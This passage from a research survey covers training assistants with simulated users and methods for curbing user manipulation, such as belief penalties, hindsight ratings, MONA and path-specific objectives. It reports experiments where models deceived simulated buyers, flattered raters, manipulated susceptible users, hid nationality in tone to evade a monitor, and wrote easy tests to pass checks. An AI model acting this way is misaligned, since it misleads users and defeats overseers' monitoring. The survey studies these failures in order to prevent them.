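| Human-based, later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When tested with the role-player, the assistant trained with the human-based simulator did as well as the assistant trained with the role-player. But the role-play-trained assistant scored about ten points lower than the other when both were tested with the human-based simulator. In a similar comparison using the second role-player, the gap also widened as conversations got longer.

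These tests ranked the two assistants in the same order as people did, but they overrated the role-play-trained one. Even with the human-based simulator, it scored 12 points above the untrained assistant, although people saw no difference. The scores came from the same two judges that had supplied the training reward, so part of the 12-point gain may reflect the judges' preferences. Testing with a new simulator can show that an assistant has adapted to one simulated user, but not that it has adapted to the judge.

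### MIMESIS

In an October 2026 paper, Phan and colleagues train their simulator, MIMESIS, in three stages. It first learns from 21 million examples to predict what people say next. It then learns to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which users reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they train it with reinforcement learning on 24 tasks, one of which requires it to act out difficult behaviour at a suitable moment. The 13 difficult behaviours come from the same 2,155 conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned, and others include adding requirements late and refusing to answer clarifying questions.

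MIMESIS-9B matched real users' behaviour in 94% of checks on one benchmark, against 81% for Claude Opus 5. On another, a judge could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time. It can also exaggerate a trait. In a shopping task, a user who dislikes sharing personal details first asks why the shop needs them, then gives a name and postcode. MIMESIS-9B, playing the same user, kept refusing and asked for a transfer.

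To test MIMESIS as a training partner, Phan and colleagues trained an 8B agent on five kinds of interactive task, with either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS playing the user. The reward came from the tasks. They then tested the agents on those five kinds of task and three new ones, with nine other language models playing the user. The average score was 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine test users, but no people took part, so it is unknown whether the advantage would hold with human users.

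In a further version, MIMESIS's private thoughts help with the training. After each reply, a coaching model reads the simulated user's thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. A copy of the agent sees the note and recalculates the probability of every token in the original reply. Each token gets a weight

$$g = \sigma\big(5\,(\log p_{\text{with note}} - \log p_{\text{without note}})\big)$$

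and training reinforces tokens with higher weights more strongly. If the note raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the weight is 0.71, and if the note lowers it to 0.4, the weight is 0.25. This raised the average score to 31.1. The agent never sees the thoughts or the notes when it replies, but it learns from them what users tend to leave unsaid.

### When the simulated user also gives the reward

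*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) makes the simulated user rate the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro read real WildChat conversations and wrote a hidden evaluation for each user message after the first. Each evaluation contains a private thought, a judgement of whether the assistant followed instructions, the user's type of reaction, a few words of feedback and a rating from 1 to 5. Gemma 3 models then learned to write the evaluation before the user's message. The thoughts and ratings are therefore Gemini's guesses at what users felt, whereas MIMESIS learned partly from users' own reports.

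Naous and colleagues checked the simulators' ratings against 909 conversations that people had rated themselves. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40 depending on the simulator's size, higher than the 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes, but it leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. The 4B simulator, which they used to train assistants, was also slightly worse than a version trained on messages alone at objecting when real users had, mainly because it missed more of their objections.

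They then trained a 1.5B assistant with different combinations of simulated user and reward. The reward was the average rating over the conversation, given either by the simulated user or by a separate 14B judge. The table shows the share of WildBench requirements that each assistant met, which was 28.8% before training:

| Simulated user in training | Reward from an outside judge | Reward from the simulated user |
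|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Trained on human messages | 40.6% | – |
| Trained on messages and evaluations | 41.1% | 41.4% |

Rewards from the simulated user worked about as well as the judge's and took less than half the computation. Their results differed by less than one point, which is similar to the variation between repeated tests of one model. The choice of simulator mattered much less than in Suh and colleagues' study, where the assistant trained with the human-based simulator met about five percentage points more of the requirements than one trained with a role-player, even though both simulators opened with a real message.

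WildBench gives the assistant a fixed conversation and checks only its next reply, so it can't show whether the two kinds of reward differ in the influence they encourage. There is still reason to expect a difference, because an assistant that changes the simulated user can change the standard that user rates it by, but not the standard an outside judge uses. The difference may be small, as it was when an outside rating replaced the mood score in the Reddit experiment.

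Realistic ratings can also reward errors that users don't notice. Naous and colleagues restricted the simulated user's private thoughts to things a user could observe, such as a skipped instruction, and ruled out judgements that the user lacked the knowledge to make. These limits make sense for simulating a user, but they can let a confident false answer earn as high a rating as a correct one.

In an example from Phan and colleagues, an assistant tells someone learning English that it has added missing commas, but its corrected sentences don't contain them. The real learner thanks it, and MIMESIS, playing the learner, responds in much the same way. Three leading chat models playing the same role all point out mistakes in the explanation. MIMESIS is the most faithful to the real user here, but if its satisfaction were the reward, the assistant would probably have been rewarded for the false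 explanation.

### What this means for influence

None of these studies measured whether an assistant trained with a particular simulator changes real people's beliefs or wishes. Some consequences follow from how the simulators work, and a few results provide indirect evidence about them.

A simulated user with a fixed goal gives the assistant no practice with goals that change. Suh and colleagues instruct the simulated user to bring the chat back to its original purpose if it strays, and the judges score the assistant against that purpose. As in CollabLLM, this removes the reward for changing the user's goal, but the assistant never has to work out whether a new goal came from the user or from its own suggestions. The summaries of what users wanted come from finished conversations, so if ChatGPT talked someone into a different project halfway through, the summary may record the new project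 as the goal from the start. Suh and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

MIMESIS was trained to change its requirements and switch tasks because the developers assigned it those behaviours. That training did not reward it for yielding to good arguments and resisting bad ones. MUSE rewards its simulated users for keeping to a profile, which may make them harder to sway than people are.

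If the reward is the user's satisfaction, and a simulated user is so easily pleased that a pleasant tone is enough to earn it, training will teach the assistant that tone. This is an inference, but it is consistent with RLVER's default user, which responded well to general encouragement. The τ-bench results show that chat models playing users make tasks easier than real users do, and by Gemini's labels, real WildChat users praised the assistant in only about 1% of their replies and criticised it in 14%. At the extreme, the last stage of the MUSE lawyer's profile is to express satisfaction. If a simulated user does this regardless of how well the assistant has done, its thanks don't show whether the assistant helped.

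Training with more realistic simulated users should make tricks that work only on chat models less rewarding, and ways of influencing real people easier to learn. The persuasion task in Phan and colleagues' experiment offers limited evidence for this. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the person being persuaded, which left eight test users. The agent's average score with them was 44.0 before training, 34.6 after training with GPT-5.5, 43.7 after training with MIMESIS, and 45.0 after training with MIMESIS and coaching. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the one trained with GPT-5.5 with all eight users, but on average it did no better than the untrained agent, so the measured benefit was avoiding the decline seen with GPT-5.5. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 may have learned arguments that worked mainly on GPT-5.5, but the experiment did not test this.

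Even a realistic simulator can become less realistic during training. Suh and colleagues warn that as the assistant changes, it may steer conversations into situations missing from the simulator's data. The simulated user may then respond in ways no person would, and the assistant can learn to exploit this. They suggest starting from real partial conversations and simulating only a few turns. That would leave less time for slow forms of influence, but also less time for the benefits of a clarifying question to appear. They also suggest retraining the simulator on fresh conversations between people and the improved assistant. If the assistant had already taught those people to expect less, the new simulator would learn their lowered expectations as normal user behaviour.

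## Methods for limiting the incentive to influence users

Making simulated users more realistic brings training closer to real use, but it doesn't remove the reward for influencing people. Researchers have tried to reduce that reward by changing what earns a score, which effects of a reply count towards the score, or how much training can change the model. Tests of people's beliefs can then show whether these methods worked.

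### Penalising false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a language model to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house, with a penalty for misleading the buyer. Another model estimates how strongly the buyer believes each of several statements about the house. The penalty, called belief misalignment, is the average amount per reply by which those beliefs move away from the truth:

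$$R_{\text{mis}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as ones and zeros, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ replies, and the double bars add up the errors. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer starts at 0.5 on both, a total error of 1. If the seller uses two replies to claim there is a garage and that belief rises to 0.9, the error grows to 1.4 and the penalty is 0.4/2 = 0.2. The penalty is negative if the seller convinces the buyer of something true, so this method rewards honest teaching instead of discouraging all influence.

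Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for measures that judge each utterance separately. A measure of any change in belief, towards or away from the truth, reached 0.74, so with only 60 dialogues the benefit of comparing beliefs with the truth is uncertain.

The next table shows the results for the house seller, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO that is not in the table, reduced misalignment to 0.20.

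| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and penalty | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 78% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues say this came without a significant sacrifice in task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not be the cause of that fall, because KTO training for the task reward alone ended with the same task reward. Imitating filtered dialogues kept the full task reward and removed about half of the misalignment.

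The formula also fails to penalize some lies and omissions. It adds up errors, so a truth can offset a lie. If the seller in the example also convinces the buyer that there is a garden, the total error returns to 1 and the penalty disappears. The formula doesn't penalize a seller for never mentioning a leak in the roof either, because a buyer who wrongly assumes that the roof is sound has the same belief before and after the conversation.

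Training also needs a list of true facts, which exists for an invented house but not for most conversations. Such a list can't cover users' wishes, which have no true value to compare against. For example, the assistant can persuade the grant applicant that a rough draft is enough without saying anything false about the grant.

### Ratings given after the consequences

A user who rates advice straight after receiving it has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore show the rater a simulated outcome first. Their theory compares two values for the same conversation:

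$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s)\big]$$

$U(s)$ measures how well things go for the user if the world is in state $s$. Foresight averages $U(s)$ over what the user believes after the conversation, $b^H$. Hindsight averages it over the predictions of a world model, $P^W$, which simulates what happens next. The developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, so a false claim in the conversation can't change the predicted outcome.

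In the main test of training with hindsight, a chatbot advises a shopper on three products, using a table of prices and features that the shopper can't see. Buying a product that lacks the required feature has a utility of −1, buying nothing has 0, and buying a suitable product has up to 1, depending on its price. Suppose the shopper needs an 8K television, which would have a utility of 1, and the shop has none. If the chatbot claims that one model is 8K and the shopper is 90% sure of it, the foresight value is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, compared with 0 for telling the truth. In hindsight, the lie is worth −1 and the truth still 0. A model trained on immediate ratings made such false claims, while the model trained with hindsight said that no product met the requirement.

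With simulated shoppers, PPO training on immediate ratings brought average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Hindsight training gave 0.41 for satisfaction and 0.18 for utility. When the 7B assistant's own model, rather than a 70B model, predicted the outcomes, utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues also tested two versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who chose products after reading prewritten replies:

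| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected only ratings at the end of the chat would have found almost no difference between these assistants.

Hindsight helps more when the rater learns about more of the future. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after $N$ steps is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. One simulated purchase may reveal whether a television is 8K, but not whether a course was worth taking for someone's career. Liang and colleagues say that more complex decisions will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

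Their theory also assumes that the user's preferences stay fixed. Judging in hindsight corrects false expectations, but a user whose preferences have changed will judge the outcome by the new ones. The grant applicant may regret the rough draft after learning that the application failed, or may have stopped caring about the grant by then. Carroll and colleagues' final objective has the same weakness, since the converted Bob approves of his conversion.

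### Penalties written during training

A developer can't list every way of exploiting a reward model in advance. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues introduced Dynalize, which adds penalties as training goes on. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller judge model checks every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

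$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The program removes a penalty when the sampled replies no longer trigger it. In the counselling experiment, the method produced 20 penalties in 200 steps, for habits such as asking several questions at once and telling clients what they had supposedly realised. The final benchmark score was 3.80 with the penalties and 3.37 with the reward model alone. On a separate creative writing task, the scores were 60.5 with the penalties and 54.8 without them, out of 100.

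The researchers also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 training comparisons that marked replies with the known bad behaviors as worse, then trained a new policy using the revised reward model. The new policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell, this time mostly because of different bad behaviors.

Multi-turn training did not prevent reward hacking by itself. Each conversation had up to four replies, and the reward was their average score. With evolving penalties, the benchmark score stayed high. Some of the 13 penalties from that run are for influencing the patient, including through inflated praise and questions that offer only the assistant's own interpretations to choose from.

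Dynalize can act only after a habit has appeared, and only if the reviewing model identifies it as bad. Its instructions also require that a judge be able to detect each habit from one reply and the conversation before it, so it could miss persuasion spread over several turns in which each reply is harmless on its own. Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the susceptible users. They found that filtering the training data with a judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

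### Ignoring reward that comes through the user state

Path-specific objectives leave the reward function alone and change which of a reply's effects the agent gets credit for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, separate out what they call the delicate state, meaning the part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which it is hard to write a good reward. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The objective gives each action $a$ the reward it would earn if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would after a default action $\bar a$:

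$$U_{\text{path}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

This removes every arrow from the action to the delicate state in the causal diagram. No path from the action to the reward then runs through the user's beliefs, so by Everitt and colleagues' theorem the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

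In the grant example, the objective would rate the rough draft by the standard the user held at the start of the conversation. That lowers the value of persuasion from 0.9 to 0.4. If the other two replies leave the standard unchanged, one update reduces the probability of persuasion from 33% to 21%, whereas an update on the ordinary user rating raised it to 42%.

The developer still has to decide what counts as delicate. If everything the user believes counts, clarifying questions and teaching lose their value too. A narrower choice, such as protecting the user's standards but not their knowledge, keeps more of the benefit, but the developer then has to separate the two in a real conversation. REFUEL's test with fixed user questions is a cruder version of the same idea, since it blocks every effect that passes through the user's messages.

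The default is also hard to estimate. The developer can simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy, assume a rule for how people normally change, or hold the user's initial state fixed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe the same person both changing and not changing. Simulations can supply the unobserved outcome, but only under further assumptions. Someone must also draw the causal diagram and measure the beliefs in it.

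An agent with no incentive to influence users may still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective in a simulated recommender system where users grow more interested in the topics they see. The objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Accurate recommendations keep showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state (here, users' preferences) can withstand unintended side effects.

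### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) cuts the link to the future instead of the link through the user. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train each action only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\big(r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i))\big)$$

The overseer's approval reflects how useful they expect the action to be later, and must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. An overseer who sees why a clarifying question would help can reward it immediately, but a reply gets no extra reward for making the user easier to please three turns later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

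The researchers tested MONA on tasks with two steps. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application, then decided on it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did not do this, and reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

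In another task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code, as judged by separate tests. Neither task involves a user, but an assistant would be doing something similar if it lowered the standard by which a user would later judge it.

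MONA can't prevent an agent from gaming its reward within a single reply. If raters like flattery, MONA trains the agent to flatter. The agent also has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results, whether or not those results follow.

MONA gives up any good strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. This is a problem for conversation, because one reason for training on whole conversations was that raters couldn't foresee the value of a reply. The single-turn baseline in the Education Dialogue experiment used a method similar to MONA, with Gemini predicting which reply would lead to a better lesson, and it performed clearly worse than MTPO-τ. Relying on far-sighted approval may therefore reduce performance a lot, although part of MTPO-τ's lead could have come from influencing the student's reactions. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for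 the systems of the time and intended it for more capable ones.

Simulating what happens next can improve the approval, but it can also undo the protection. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. They rank sources of approval by safety and place simulations in which the AI itself continues the task near the bottom, because the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. CollabLLM's look-ahead also has the AI continue the task in simulation.

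They criticise hindsight ratings for the same reason, because these ratings reward any strategy that produces a good outcome, including ones that nobody understands. Liang and colleagues have the opposite worry, that the assistant will corrupt a rater's predictions. Which danger is greater depends on who gives the ratings. Hindsight helps most when the rater is a user whom the assistant has just persuaded, since that user is a poor forecaster, and is less necessary when the rater is a separate overseer who can recognise persuasion.

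### What a KL penalty can't do

Most of the algorithms already include a KL penalty, which limits how much influence a policy can learn. But the penalty measures how far the reply probabilities move, not whether the change is good for the user. In the grant example, the update based on user ratings favours persuasion and has a KL divergence of 0.03 from the starting policy. The update based on task success favours the clarifying question and has a KL divergence of 0.13. A limit of 0.05 would therefore allow all of the harmful update but only part of the helpful one.

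A stronger penalty limits the increase in both persuasion and use of the clarifying question. With $\beta$ ten times as large, one update on user ratings would raise persuasion to 34% instead of 42%, and one update on task success would raise use of the clarifying question to 36% instead of 57%. The penalty also preserves whatever the reference model already does, so if that model flatters people, the penalty won't discourage flattery.

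Reward hacking has occurred in experiments despite KL penalties. Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model with a KL term, but it still learned to exploit the reward model. Liang and colleagues' objective also includes a KL term, and the model trained on immediate ratings still led simulated shoppers into bad purchases.

### Testing beliefs before and after

Only a test with people can show how an assistant affects them, whatever changes a developer makes in training. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. Each statement matched a possible hidden aim of the chatbot, such as "Paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices". Ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, and harmful instructions roughly doubled the odds that someone moved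 towards the harmful belief.

The researchers then checked whether automatic detectors of manipulation could replace this kind of test. Of nine measures from earlier work, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14. Manipulative text can fail to persuade anyone, and ordinary-looking advice can change minds.

Language models that read the conversation and predicted the new rating did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Even so, the best model's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody would change their mind. Belief-based penalties depend on a model's estimate of what the listener believes, and that estimate may be good enough for a simulated buyer but too noisy to use as a reward with real people.

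A before-and-after test of a trained assistant needs a comparison group that talks to the untrained version, because people's ratings also change for other reasons. The changes in this study had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that much variation, a test needs about 300 people per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two assistants, and about 1,900 per assistant for a two-point difference. The average change can also be small even when a few users are harmed. If an assistant moves the ratings of 2% of its users by 40 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average changes by less than one point.

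The participants gave their second rating right after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the changes lasted. It also measured only beliefs, not wishes or standards. A large change may mean the assistant taught someone something, so a developer still has to check the change against the facts, or against a goal the user stated beforehand, to judge whether it was good.

### Which algorithms these methods have been tried with

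| Method | Trained with | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for false beliefs | PPO, REINFORCE, KTO | A simulated house buyer |
| Hindsight ratings | PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO | Advice on shopping, restaurants and courses |
| Evolving penalties | A variant of GRPO | Counselling and story writing |
| Path-specific objectives | Gradient descent with an outer loop that copies the best learners | A simulated recommender, without a language model |
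| MONA | Basic policy-gradient methods and exact planning | Two-step tasks and a small grid world, without users |
| KL penalty | MTPO, multi-turn RLHF, REFUEL | Simulated lessons, sales and question-answering |

Several of the multi-turn systems described earlier also use PPO, DPO, KTO or GRPO, so some of the methods in this section should transfer to them easily. But the experiments described earlier with MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM used none of the first five methods. Their own restrictions, such as CollabLLM's token penalty, serve other purposes. IterPO's negotiation experiments did not even use a KL penalty.

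A belief penalty would fit REFUEL most easily, because REFUEL already compares the final scores of two conversations with the same beginning. Penalties for false beliefs the user already held when the conversations split would largely cancel, leaving mainly the effect of the replies that differ. MTPO has no numerical reward to subtract a penalty from, so the judge would have to consider false beliefs when comparing conversations. In a tutoring task, for example, the judge could be asked which student ended with fewer misconceptions. Hindsight ratings could be added the same way, by showing the judge how each student later did on a test.

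MONA is harder to combine with these algorithms because it removes the credit for later turns that they were designed to provide. IterPO and Sotopia-RL are not forms of MONA, even though they update one reply at a time, because their scores come from how past conversations turned out.
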